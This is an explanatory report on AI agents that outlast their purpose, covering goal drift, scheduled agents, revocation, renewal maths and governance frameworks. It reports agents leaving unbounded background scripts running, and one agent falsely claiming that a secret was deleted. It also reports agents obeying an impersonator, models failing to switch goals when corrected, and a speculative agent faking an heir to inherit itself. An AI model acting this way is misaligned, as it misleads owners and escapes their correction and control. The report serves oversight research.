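An agent should drop a goal when its owner withdraws it, but not when a news article or an impatient colleague argues against it. Research on goal drift mostly focuses on resisting such arguments. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a supervising model that watches an agent at work and steers it back to its original goal. On seven sets of search questions, the supervisor raised the agent's score by an average of 6.7 points, with about one intervention per task. The goal of each question never changed, so the training rewarded only keeping to the original goal. If an owner changed the goal and nobody updated the supervisor, the supervisor could push the agent back towards the old goal.

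Arike and colleagues tested agents in a simulated investment fund and found that they had most trouble when they had to drop a temporary goal and return to the main one. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. Then they kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its replies with random sentences. The agent drifted more when the record contained more of these random sentences. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

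Old goals also persisted when agents failed to undo their earlier actions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested its money in line with the restored goal, but it sometimes failed to sell shares it had bought for the temporary one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, newer models that took over from a weaker agent similarly invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. An owner who changes an agent's goal should therefore check what the agent has left in place, such as the Bristol caterer, as well as what it does next.

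*Inherited Goal Drift*, from March 2026, warns that agents which resist drift "may also lack corrigibility", meaning they may be harder to correct. In one experiment, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Both had shown almost no drift when the researchers only pressured them to abandon a goal.

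Agents that kept to the old goal may have done so because they hold goals steadily, but they may also have been imitating their own earlier actions or giving in to new pressure. The prompt changed without announcement, and the agents then received messages arguing for profit. Other models both held their goal under pressure and switched when the prompt changed. GPT-5.1 switched reliably, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering switched in most runs. A steady agent is therefore not necessarily harder to redirect, but testing for one trait reveals little about the other, so developers need to test for both.

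The right response also depends on who gives the new instruction. In another experiment, the agent's system prompt set profit as its goal, and a user told it to cut emissions. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models usually followed the user. GPT-5.1's behaviour is safer if the user has no authority to change the goal. But if the person who wrote the system prompt has left, a user who notices that the goal is out of date may be unable to change it by telling the agent.

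## AI agents left running without an end date

An agent's objective can also go out of date when nobody gives it a new instruction. For example, a manager may set up an agent to book a meeting room in Leeds every month, then leave the company without mentioning the agent to anyone. A language model does nothing between requests, so the bookings continue only if other software keeps starting the agent.

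### What keeps an agent going

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant, activates its agent on a schedule. A *heartbeat* wakes the agent at a fixed interval, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist stored in a file. A *cron job* runs a particular task at a set time, such as a briefing at 7 a.m. every day.

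At the default interval, an agent wakes 48 times a day, or about 17,500 times a year. If nothing on the checklist needs attention, the agent replies with a code that OpenClaw hides from the user. An owner whose agent has nothing to do may therefore get no reminder that it is still running.

Each time the agent runs, OpenClaw gives the model files containing the agent's instructions and a profile of the user. The agent also keeps long-term notes and a daily log. It can edit all of these files, including its instructions, but an old instruction stays in force until the agent or a person removes it.

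The agent also needs passwords or access tokens to do anything outside its own machine. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the term *authority persistence* for permission to act that lasts beyond the original interaction, and treats it as separate from memory and unfinished tasks. An owner can easily remove one and leave the others, because clearing the agent's notes does not cancel its e-mail password, and cancelling the password does not stop the heartbeat.

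### Two weeks with live agents

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual machine that ran day and night, and had access to e-mail and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. Most of the researchers did not own the agents and had no administrative control over them.

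One agent had an instruction to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when a message was finished. The team first asked the agent to invent its own way of tracking replies and eventually told it to answer only unread messages. Getting the instruction right took several days.

The researchers also tried to start endless loops on purpose, in four ways:

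| Request | What the agents did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Check for changed files until nothing changes | One agent checked for about three minutes | It stopped by itself |
| Keep updating a file and watch whether it goes out of date | One agent started two background scripts with no stop condition | It reported that set-up was complete and left them running |
| Compare notes with another agent | One agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself | It ended the conversation after about six minutes |
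| Reply to everything the other agent posts | Two agents talked for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol | They stopped their relay jobs |

The second request had the most lasting effect. A researcher asked the agent what would happen if it did the same for ten files. The agent correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. These simple scripts don't need a language model, so they could keep running even if the owner stopped paying for one.

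The February version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that the conversation in the fourth test lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The revised report and the project's home page (Bau Lab, 2026) give its length as about an hour. The new figure changes the finding, because the agents ended the loop without their owner's help. Bau Lab's *Suggestions* page lists other corrections that came from checking the paper against its logs.

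Before the tests, the owner saw two agents replying to each other, mistook the exchange for a loop, and shut one down in a panic. A person had been prompting them every few messages.

Agents can also use up resources without looping. When a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent e-mails with attachments of about 10 MB, and the mail server stopped working after ten of them. The agents had not warned their owner about the growing storage use.

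These counterexamples cannot show how often such failures happen. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and the team deliberately departed from OpenClaw's security advice that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent. The agents also had unrestricted command-line access to their machines, which is not the default.

The agents seldom scheduled work unless an owner told them to, and usually asked people for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. Many scheduled jobs failed to run until a software update on 10 February. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about agents that carry out an open-ended request too literally than about agents that set up permanent jobs unprompted, at least with models from early 2026.

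### How many agents outlast their purpose?

Few cases of an agent outlasting a project or an employee are well documented. Such cases may be rare, but a company that finds a forgotten agent also has little reason to publicise it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds much stronger public evidence about agents completing short, bounded tasks than about agents managing obligations for weeks or months.

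*Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents on their systems, while only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the figures as rough. The figures also don't measure how many agents have outlived their purpose, since an unapproved agent may be in daily use and an approved one may have had no purpose for a year.

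There is some evidence that most agents stop quickly. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined 15,082 accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The median account was active for about two and a half minutes, and 13% were still active after three days. These figures probably understate how long agents last, because an agent that stops posting may still be running elsewhere, and accounts created near the end of the study could only be observed briefly. Even so, many people evidently try an agent once and lose interest. The 13% amounts to nearly 2,000 accounts, and nobody knows how many of those agents had an owner still paying attention.

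### Zittrain's "time to live"

In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, warns about "set-it-and-forget-it" agents that keep running after whoever started them is gone. Most online services require regular payments, which give the customer a reason to reconsider, but someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance. In Zittrain's example, a person spends $500 on a bot that harasses an enemy wherever they appear online, and the bot keeps running after the person has forgotten the grudge.

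Zittrain takes his remedy from the internet's own design. Each packet of data carries a number called its *time to live*. Each router that handles the packet subtracts one from this number and discards the packet if it reaches zero, so a misdirected packet cannot circulate forever. Zittrain proposes that an agent should likewise pause after a certain number of steps until a person restarts it. This is a form of renewal that counts steps instead of days. A label would show other systems how many steps the agent was allowed, so that they could be wary of an agent allowed a million.

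The limit could also be on time, or on impact, such as money spent or messages sent. If each heartbeat counted as one step, a limit of 1,000 steps would stop an idle OpenClaw agent after three weeks, while a limit of a million would let it run for 57 years. A busy agent might use up 1,000 steps in a day. Time limits are therefore better for stopping idle, forgotten agents, and step limits for stopping busy ones. A limit on impact stops an agent that does a lot of damage in a few steps, much as a working position limit would have stopped Knight Capital's trading system.

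A step limit is harder to enforce on agents than a hop limit is on packets. Each router on a packet's path lowers the packet's remaining count, which the packet cannot change. But an agent that can edit its own files could also edit its limit, and the two background scripts in the loop test used no agent steps, so a step limit would not have stopped them. Whoever supplies the computing power or the credentials would have to enforce the limit. Any helper the agent starts would also have to draw on the agent's remaining steps, or an agent with ten steps left could start a helper with a thousand.

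*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that a kill switch works only if its designers can specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is often impossible when agents face unfamiliar situations. This is a good objection to switches that respond to particular events, but a time limit avoids most of it because the owner has to estimate only how long the task will last, not what might go wrong.

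The paper's other objection, that human oversight is costly and undermines the autonomy people want from agents, applies more strongly to renewal. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that people who face thousands of permission requests will approve them by reflex. A person with 50 agents could manage a yearly renewal for each, about one a week, but would soon stop reading the requests if every agent sent one daily. Pausing an agent can also do harm, for example if it orders a clinic's supplies and stops while its owner is on holiday. A warning before the deadline and a second person who can renew would reduce that risk.

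Someone who uses a bot against an enemy has no reason to label it honestly. Zittrain proposes making labels common enough that businesses become suspicious of agents without them. This works only once most honest operators label their agents, and he suggests encouraging them by capping the legal liability of those who do. He compares the labels to licence plates, which let the authorities trace a driver without revealing the driver's name to everyone on the road. At a February 2026 workshop that Zittrain helped to organise, it was still an open question whether standards for identifying agents could come from industry, regulation or some new form of collaboration, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026).

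An organisation can adopt simpler rules without waiting for a standard. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The written purpose is useful because an agent usually stores only its instruction. A new manager who finds the instruction "book a room in Leeds every month" cannot tell whether anyone still needs the room. If the owner had added "for the Leeds project team's review meeting", the manager could easily check whether that meeting still takes place.

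*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead proposes a standard way for users to say that an agent must leave when its task is complete. The system would then remove the agent's access and scheduled jobs, and the user would have to restart or reinstall it to use it again. A less strict setting would let the agent stay but not start anything unprompted. Removing an agent on completion suits a task with a clear end, such as booking a flight, but an agent that answers e-mail still needs an end date because its task is never complete.

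### Taking an agent out of service

The company has to find the Leeds agent before it can decommission it. Staff can search scheduled jobs, cloud accounts, payments to AI companies, and the list of programs with access to the booking system. The booking records may not help, because they may show only the manager's name. South notes that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's own.

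If the agent used the manager's own login, it would probably fail when the company closed her account. South recommends giving agents separate identities that show on whose behalf they act. This makes them easier to trace, but closing the manager's account would no longer stop the agent by accident, so someone has to remember to close the agent's account as well.

The company then has to name a new owner who can decide whether anyone still needs the bookings. The system must also verify that person's authority. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed his display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel with an agent. The agent accepted his request to shut down, deleted its memory files and reassigned administrative access. It had detected the wrong user ID in the original channel, but this did not carry over to the new channel. An owner should therefore stop an agent through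 the password-protected account that hosts it, not by sending it a chat message.

Next, the owner should switch off the schedule and end any running sessions. If the schedule stays on, the next heartbeat will start a new session. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for managing agents, separates an agent's lasting identity from any one running copy so that the agent can restart without losing its authority. This makes the agent more reliable, but it also means that ending a process does not retire the agent. The owner also cannot rely on the agent to stop itself. One of Shapira and colleagues' agents said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute itself and replied whenever someone new addressed it.

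The owner also has to withdraw the agent's credentials, including any that it passed on. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that sub-agents may have their own credentials and memories. They consider revoking an agent's access harder than removing a departing employee's. In their review, an agent can be registered, active, suspended or retired. Suspending the Leeds agent before deleting it is a useful trial, because someone will probably complain if it was doing something important.

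The company should deal with the agent's memory last, because its notes and logs may be the best record of which sub-agents it started and which bookings are pending. The AOS design requires termination to leave a record of the agent's final state. The company should then store the files where no other agent will load them, since a replacement that read the old instructions might start booking the room again.

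Someone also has to check that any deletion worked. When a researcher asked one of the agents to delete an e-mail containing a secret, the agent had no tool for deleting messages. It reset its local mail program instead and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website.

### Why revoking a permission does not recall the work

Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already handed to other systems. Suppose an agent schedules a payment with a bank on Tuesday, to go out on Friday. On Wednesday the agent's owner cancels the task, ends the process and revokes the access token. If the bank checked the token only when it accepted the order, the payment will still go out.

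Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what each sign of a successful shutdown proves:

| What the owner sees | What it proves | What can still take effect |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the request | Work already under way, sub-tasks, messages already passed on |
| The process has ended | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs, other credentials |
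| The token no longer works | The service that issued it will reject it | Work already accepted, credentials derived from the token |
| One service has no work pending | That service's own list is clear | A message on its way from another service |

Common protocols for connecting agents treat cancellation as a request, which is reasonable because a remote service may already have done something it cannot undo. But an owner who takes confirmation of the cancellation as proof that everything has stopped will sometimes be wrong.

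Zhu and Wang's solution has two main parts, the *cut* and the *fence*. Every grant of authority carries a version number, and the cut retires the current number at shutdown so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then installs a fence, which checks the number when an action takes effect. In the example, the bank would check the number again on Friday, find it retired and refuse the payment.

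The tests show why the fence is necessary. An action the agent had already scheduled went through in both runs that used only cancellation and in the one that used only the cut. The fence blocked it in both ordinary runs, after a restart, and when an outdated process tried to carry it out. The tests used no real outside services, so they confirm the logic of the design but do not show how it would work with an actual bank.

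The system marks a shutdown complete only when every service has reported and the messages sent between services match those received. If a report is missing, the result stays "indeterminate" however long the owner waits. A service that offers no way to check or block pending work therefore prevents a definite result, and many existing services may lack such a feature.

If the finance department uses the same payment agent as the cancelled project, stopping everything connected with that agent would also stop finance's payments. Zhu and Wang's system lets such work continue only if it has valid authority of its own and formally switches to that authority. Without this requirement, the cancelled project's permissions could remain in use through the shared agent.

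None of this reverses actions that have already taken effect. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats *rollback*, which voids or undoes an agent's actions, as a separate tool. A bank may be able to return a payment and a hotel may cancel a booking, but someone who has read an e-mail will still know what it said.

### Registries that flag old agents

A registry can prompt an owner to review an agent before anyone reports a problem. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes one built on Amazon's cloud platform that records when each agent last passed an evaluation. After seven days without a new evaluation, the registry flags the agent as stale and has it tested again. An agent that fails becomes "deprecated", which means other agents can still find it but receive a warning. After a 30-day grace period, the registry can retire it.

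Kang and Wang tried the registry on six agents that answered personnel questions. None went seven days without evaluation during the trial, so they backdated the records to check that the registry would flag an agent that had. The retirement process was also partly hypothetical. One agent passed with a correctness score of 0.80, although the stated minimum was 0.90. The trial shows that a registry can run such checks, but it gives little evidence of how reliably they would catch a failing agent in a company with hundreds of agents.

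The evaluation also tests how well an agent does its job, so an agent doing an unnecessary job could still pass. The Leeds agent would pass every week if the test was whether it booked the right room. A registry would need a second check, requiring a named person to say whether the work should continue, and would have to suspend the agent if nobody answered.

Kang and Wang's system also retires an agent only once nothing is using it. This protects people who depend on the agent, but two forgotten agents that called each other could keep each other in service indefinitely. A registry also cannot flag agents that nobody registered, so the company would still have to search for them.

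### When the owner has died

An agent can lose its owner through death as well as resignation, and when the owner dies there may be no employer to take over. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of independent computers. Such an agent can have its own digital wallet and pay for its computing with what it earns by trading. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the agent keeps running until its money runs out, and anyone who adds money later can restart it.

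Some of this already exists. The paper describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents have wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successor agents. Some run on hardware that hides the agents' keys even from the people who deployed them. If the person who deployed such an agent died, the heirs could have a death certificate and a court order but no way to stop it. Sekoia had the opposite problem with PlugX because it was able to act but lacked the authority to do so.

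Hu and Fangting see three options when an agent's owner dies: terminate the agent, let it operate without an owner, or require someone to inherit it. They explore the third through a fictional technical standard dated 2035, which requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. Once a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, the community votes on a new owner.

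They then look for ways to abuse their own rule. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agent. Automatic transfer at death could also give someone a motive to murder the owner of a valuable agent. In their last scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks, uses them to create a fake human heir, and inherits itself. Making identity checks stronger also makes a convincing fake more valuable.

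This is speculative design, with language models helping to play both sides, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of these attacks is. Most agents are also much easier to stop. An OpenClaw agent on a rented server depends on a hosting company and usually on a paid model provider, and either can cut it off. If the owner's bank card is cancelled, the agent may eventually be shut down even if nobody intended it. Until then, it can keep sending emails in a dead person's name. An owner can reduce that risk by setting an expiry date and leaving a trusted person a list of the agent's accounts.

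## Which practices limit the harm, compared across the cases

The right practice depends on what prevents people from stopping the system in time. An expiry date would stop a dead person's e-mail agent, but it would have done little to help Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The table compares all eight cases using the same four questions.

| Case | What kept it acting? | Could it perceive the change? | Who could stop it? | What happened when people tried? |
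|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary landmines | Nothing more was needed | No | Whoever controls the land and can find the mines | Clearance works but often takes decades |
| Self-destructing mines | A battery | No, it only had a timer | Nobody needed to, except where the timer failed | Most destroyed themselves, but deminers still had to search the ground |
| Prediction models | A supply of data | Only if someone compared forecasts with outcomes | The organisation using the model | Retraining often restored accuracy but cannot correct an outdated target |
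| Sepsis alert | Patient records | No, but nurses noticed | A hospital committee | The committee paused the alerts within a month |
| Knight Capital | A live server and a reused flag | No, the record of completed orders never reached it | Knight's technology staff | Their first attempt spread the fault to seven more servers |
| PlugX | Infected computers and USB drives | No | Sekoia had the means, and governments had the authority | They cleaned only a small share of the infected computers |
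| Agents given new instructions | A task still in progress | Yes, but they often misapplied it | The user | Restating the current request helped somewhat |
| Agents left running | A schedule, passwords and paid computing | Rarely, because nobody told them | The account holder or the hosting company | Work already handed to other systems could continue |

Only the agents given new instructions were reliably told about the change. In several other cases people noticed it first, but some of them had no way to stop the system. For example, a nurse could not switch off the sepsis alert, and a Syrian farmer cannot disarm a minefield.

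Every system except the ordinary mine also needed a continuing supply of something, such as power, data or a valid password. Whoever controls the supply can arrange for it to run out. The battery in a self-destructing mine works this way, and a company that issues passwords to AI agents could set them to expire.

### Expiry and renewal

Expiry has had the largest field test. US forces scattered about 117,000 self-destructing mines in 1991, and even the Army's pessimistic estimate implies that at least 95% of such mines destroy themselves as intended. The evidence on how many of the rest can still explode is much weaker. Expiry also requires someone to guess in advance how long a system will be useful. Stuxnet's makers chose a stop date too late to keep the worm from spreading far beyond its targets.

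None of the eight cases tests renewal on a machine. The closest is the FBI's authority to delete PlugX, which lapsed every 14 days unless a judge renewed it. But the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes something close to renewal for an AI agent. Terminal 3, a data-privacy firm in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a new digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most the agent may pay out in total. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow.

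If the director issued no credential, the agent presumably could not pay anyone that month. The design also prevents the agent from editing the limit. The framework gives no figures on errors or missed payments, so the example shows that renewal is practical but not how much harm it prevents.

Some systems let certain permissions expire but keep others. In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, a user's approval to edit files ends with the session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can require approval again if a later command looks suspicious. This helps against attackers, but it doesn't catch a command that has become unnecessary, because that command looks the same as when the user approved it.

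### How long a system stays stale

Suppose an owner reviews a system every T days and the context can end at any moment. On average it ends halfway between two reviews. If the owner then needs *a* days to act, the average stale time is

T/2 + a

With a review every 90 days and 10 days to act on it, a system is stale for an average of 45 + 10 = 55 days. Under renewal, the system stops by default at the deadline, so the time to act (*a*) is zero, and a 7-day renewal period leaves the system stale for an average of 3.5 days.

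| Arrangement | Average stale time, attentive owner | Average stale time, owner gone |
|---|---|---|
| Review every 90 days, 10 days to act | 55 days | No limit |
| Review every 7 days, 10 days to act | 13.5 days | No limit |
| Renewal every 90 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Renewal every 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |

Shortening the interval brings most of the improvement when the system has an attentive owner. Once the owner has gone, only what happens by default matters, so even an infrequent renewal is far better than a frequent review that nobody carries out.

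These figures assume that an owner who is present actually considers each renewal. Suppose the owner does so only a fraction *d* of the time and otherwise approves by reflex. A stale system then survives for 1/d − 1 extra periods on average, and the stale time becomes

T/2 + T(1/d − 1)

The system stays stale for 10.5 days if its owner considers half of the weekly requests, and for 66.5 days if the owner considers a tenth of them, which is longer than under a careful quarterly review. The weekly requests and the quarterly review break even when the owner considers about one request in eight. These estimates are probably optimistic, because someone who approves by reflex one week is likely to do it again the next.

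IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast responses may mean they are approving without looking. Rejection rates are harder to interpret for renewals, because most renewals should go through. If agents stay useful for two years on average, a careful owner should refuse about one in 104 weekly requests. An owner with one agent could reasonably refuse none all year, but an owner with 50 agents would receive 2,600 requests and should refuse about 25, so refusing none would be a clear warning sign that they were approving without looking.

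Renewal also stops systems that people still need, for example when an owner is ill or misses an e-mail. Suppose a system is useful for two years, its owner misses 2% of deadlines, and each miss leaves it off for two days. Weekly renewal would wrongly stop the system about twice, for four days in all. Quarterly renewal would probably never do so. If a day of wrongful stoppage costs *k* times as much as a stale day, the total cost over the system's life, measured in stale days, is

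T/2 + k × 0.02 × 2 × 730/T

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(58.4k). For an agent that books meeting rooms, a missed day and an unnecessary day might do about the same harm, and the best interval is 7.6 days. For an agent that orders a clinic's supplies, a missed day might do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, and the best interval is 76 days.

If a second person can also renew, and each independently misses 2% of deadlines, they both miss the same deadline only 0.04% of the time, and the clinic's best interval falls from 76 days to 11. The clinic can then use a short interval without much risk of running out of supplies.

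Whatever the interval, some units may fail to expire. If a share p of N units fails, pN remain. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents on weekly renewal, 1% of them do not stop, and those 100 run for another three years. Averaged over all 10,000 agents, the stale time is

0.99 × 3.5 + 0.01 × 1,095 = 14.4 days

About 11 of the 14.4 days come from the 100 failures. Switching to daily renewal would reduce the average only to 11.4 days, while a backup that promptly stopped nine out of ten failures would reduce it to 4.6. Amended Protocol II requires scattered antipersonnel mines to have a backup as well as a self-destruct mechanism. For an agent, the backup could be a password that expires even if the program that should stop the agent has crashed.

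### Monitoring, recall and a named owner

The evidence for monitoring is good where true outcomes arrive quickly. In Toronto, for example, updating a hospital model when a monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. But the test used past records and measured accuracy, not whether patients did better.

Monitoring fails when outcomes arrive late, when the recorded outcome no longer matches the purpose, or when nobody responds to a warning, as happened at Knight. IMDA suggests deciding in advance what each kind of alert should trigger. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may pause the agent until a person has reviewed them.

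Performance monitoring cannot detect that a task has become pointless if the system still performs it well. The Singapore framework partly addresses this by listing changes in the business context, along with model updates and unusual behaviour, as events that should trigger a review. Someone still has to report the change in context. A company could add the question "which agents depend on this?" to the checklists it already uses when it closes a project or an employee leaves.

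Sometimes a team can supply the missing information as data. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a client's documents. Early in development, it gave wrong answers when it used expired documents or old questionnaires based on them. The team recorded each document's version and expiry date and used fixed rules to select only current documents. This took the decision away from the language model, which seems wise given how often models use outdated facts. The rules work only if someone enters the correct dates.

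Recall has a mixed record. At the University of Michigan's hospital, one committee controlled one system and could switch off the alerts once it decided to. Recall was much harder with PlugX, where the removal commands reached at most about a tenth of the number of addresses seen on a single day. These cases are good evidence that recall needs a working connection, legal authority and somebody who knows there is a problem. The same connection could also have let criminals in. For AI agents, IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when the people who should approve them are unreachable, so that a lost connection stops the action.

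The effect of a named owner is hard to isolate because neither Michigan's committee nor the Mine Ban Treaty's clearance duty has a fair comparison. Assigning an owner is still worthwhile because renewal, monitoring and recall all need someone to make a decision.

The owner's duties should include asking whether the work is still needed. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, a "use case owner" has to confirm that an agent system for drafting reports serves a legitimate business need. The role fails if its holder leaves and nobody takes over, or if the holder has no way to stop the system. Assigning the role to a post instead of a person helps with the first problem, as long as someone fills the post.

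### Limits on what a system can do

A limit on total activity does not require anyone to understand what has gone wrong. At Knight, a working limit of $500 million on the gross position would have cut the loss to roughly $35 million. This is an estimate from one case, but the evidence for connecting such limits to fast systems is fairly strong. The limits fail when someone sets them too high, as Merrill Lynch did.

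Activity limits do little to prevent slow harm. An agent that books one unnecessary room a month would never reach a sensible daily limit. Each mine is already limited to one explosion, but that one explosion can kill or maim the person who steps on it.

The evidence for narrower objectives is mostly anecdotal. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers needed several days to narrow an agent's e-mail instruction enough to stop its repeated replies. Antivehicle mines caused about a tenth as many recorded casualties as factory-made antipersonnel mines in 2024, as one would expect if most antivehicle mines need a vehicle's weight to go off. The comparison is weak, though, because it isn't adjusted for how many of each type were in the ground.

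Limiting when a system may act can help, as can limiting what it does. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of its customers' wealth. The agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make the decisions. They cannot keep working after the bank closes the workflow. But they draft according to the bank's guidelines, so their memos could still be out of date if the guidelines changed and nobody gave them the new version.

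Another approach is to limit an unattended system to actions that people can undo. Dayos, a software company, lets an agent handle low-risk, reversible requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. These make up 60% of its support tickets. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of the fully automated work every two weeks. Restricting the agent this way limits the damage from a stale objective without Dayos having to predict how the objective will go stale. The case study does not report error rates.

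### Removal

Of these practices, only removal deals with what is left after a system has stopped. A destroyed mine cannot hurt anyone, and Power Peg could not have restarted if Knight had deleted every copy in 2003. Removal almost certainly works on the mines and copies people find, and when it fails, it is usually because they missed some.

The chance of missing a copy rises quickly with the number of copies. If a technician overlooks 2% of servers, the chance of missing at least one of eight, as happened at Knight, is about 15%. If a second technician with the same error rate independently checks the work, the chance falls to 0.3%. But with 1,000 copies, even two technicians have about a one in three chance of missing at least one. A large system therefore needs an automated search for remaining copies, and its owner should revoke permissions centrally so that a missed copy can do less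 harm.

Removal can also destroy something that people still need, which is the reason for suspending a system first, as with the Leeds agent.

### How far the comparison with mines holds

The most important difference is that software can get new information after it is deployed. A mine's designers have to use elapsed time as a substitute for the end of a war, but an AI agent can check a calendar to see whether a meeting is still happening, so its stop conditions can be much more accurate. A timer is still worth keeping, because agents often misinterpret new information. In the *STALE* tests, even the best existing model usually complied with requests based on an outdated fact.

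Software owners can also update thousands of copies at once, which is impossible in mine clearance, but one mistake can then affect every copy. If each of 10,000 mines has an independent 1% chance of failing to expire, about 100 will stay active, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If 10,000 agents share expiry code that has a 1% chance of being disabled by a bug, the expected number still active is also 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. Mines can share defects too, such as a bad batch of batteries, but shared defects are much more likely with identical software. A backup for software should therefore not rely on the same code.

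Once people stop laying mines in a field, the number of mines there can only fall. But worms copy themselves and agents can start other agents, so a count made at deployment may soon be wrong. Keeping track of them requires a register that updates when a new copy starts, and no such register exists for a worm like PlugX.

The harm also differs greatly. Mines and explosive remnants killed at least 1,955 people in 2025, while the software cases mostly involved lost money, wasted time and poor forecasts. An owner can often cancel an unwanted booking or correct a forecast, but Knight could not simply cancel its trades, and a misleading sepsis score can affect whether a patient gets treatment in time. A typical forgotten agent is clearly far less dangerous than a mine, though the size of the difference is unknown because no worldwide count of harm from stale software exists.

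Expiry rules should be stricter for systems that can do more harm. A mine left live for one more day can take off someone's leg, so it makes sense for mines to expire early even if that sometimes inconveniences an army. A needless room booking does little harm, and strict expiry for every office agent could easily do more harm than good. Strict expiry is easier to justify when an agent can spend money, contact strangers or affect someone's medical care.

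Several lessons apply to both mines and agents. Owners disappear in both cases, so a system is safer if it stops on its own. A second stopping mechanism is valuable because the first will sometimes fail. Recording each system when it is deployed saves a great deal of searching later. Stopped systems also still need removing, because a dead mine still contains explosive and a stopped agent is harmless only until someone restarts it or steals its passwords.

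### What general AI rules ask for

None of the main general frameworks requires an AI system to have an end date. They generally ask for responsibilities to be assigned, but not for one named person to have both the authority and the means to stop the system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for an inventory of AI systems, documented roles, and procedures for decommissioning systems safely. It also calls for organisations to re-evaluate the business value of existing systems and to record the assumptions behind a system's purpose and use. Those assumptions are much of what a later owner would need to judge whether the context has changed.

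In the framework's companion playbook, NIST lists reasons to deactivate or decommission a system, including that it has reached the end of its lifetime or that its risks exceed what the organisation will accept. NIST recommends working out what depends on the system, arranging a backup, and preserving material for later investigation. It also suggests that organisations document who is responsible for decommissioning and whether they have procedures for retiring a system that is no longer needed.

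This advice is useful, but its main trigger for deactivation is performance or outcomes "inconsistent with intended use". That trigger would miss an agent that books an unnecessary room, because the agent is performing as intended. The question about systems that are no longer needed covers this case better, but each organisation is left to decide when to ask it.

Singapore's framework comes closest to requiring expiry for agents. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The version IMDA published in May recommends that an agent's permissions generally last only for a set time or session. It also recommends a central system for tracking agents and removing identities that are no longer needed. An agent whose permissions had all lapsed could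 do little, even if it had no end date itself.

The same guidance recommends linking each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A department is more likely than an individual to outlast a change of staff, but everyone in it may assume that someone else is responsible. A supervising agent is a weaker choice because it can lose its own owner. For reliable ownership, the chain of supervision should end with a person.

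Australia has stronger wording for its own government. *Statement 40* of its government AI standard says agencies "must" define what they are decommissioning and why, analyse the effects and tell people about the retirement in advance. These criteria help an agency retire a system properly once it has decided to, but they do not set a date for making that decision.

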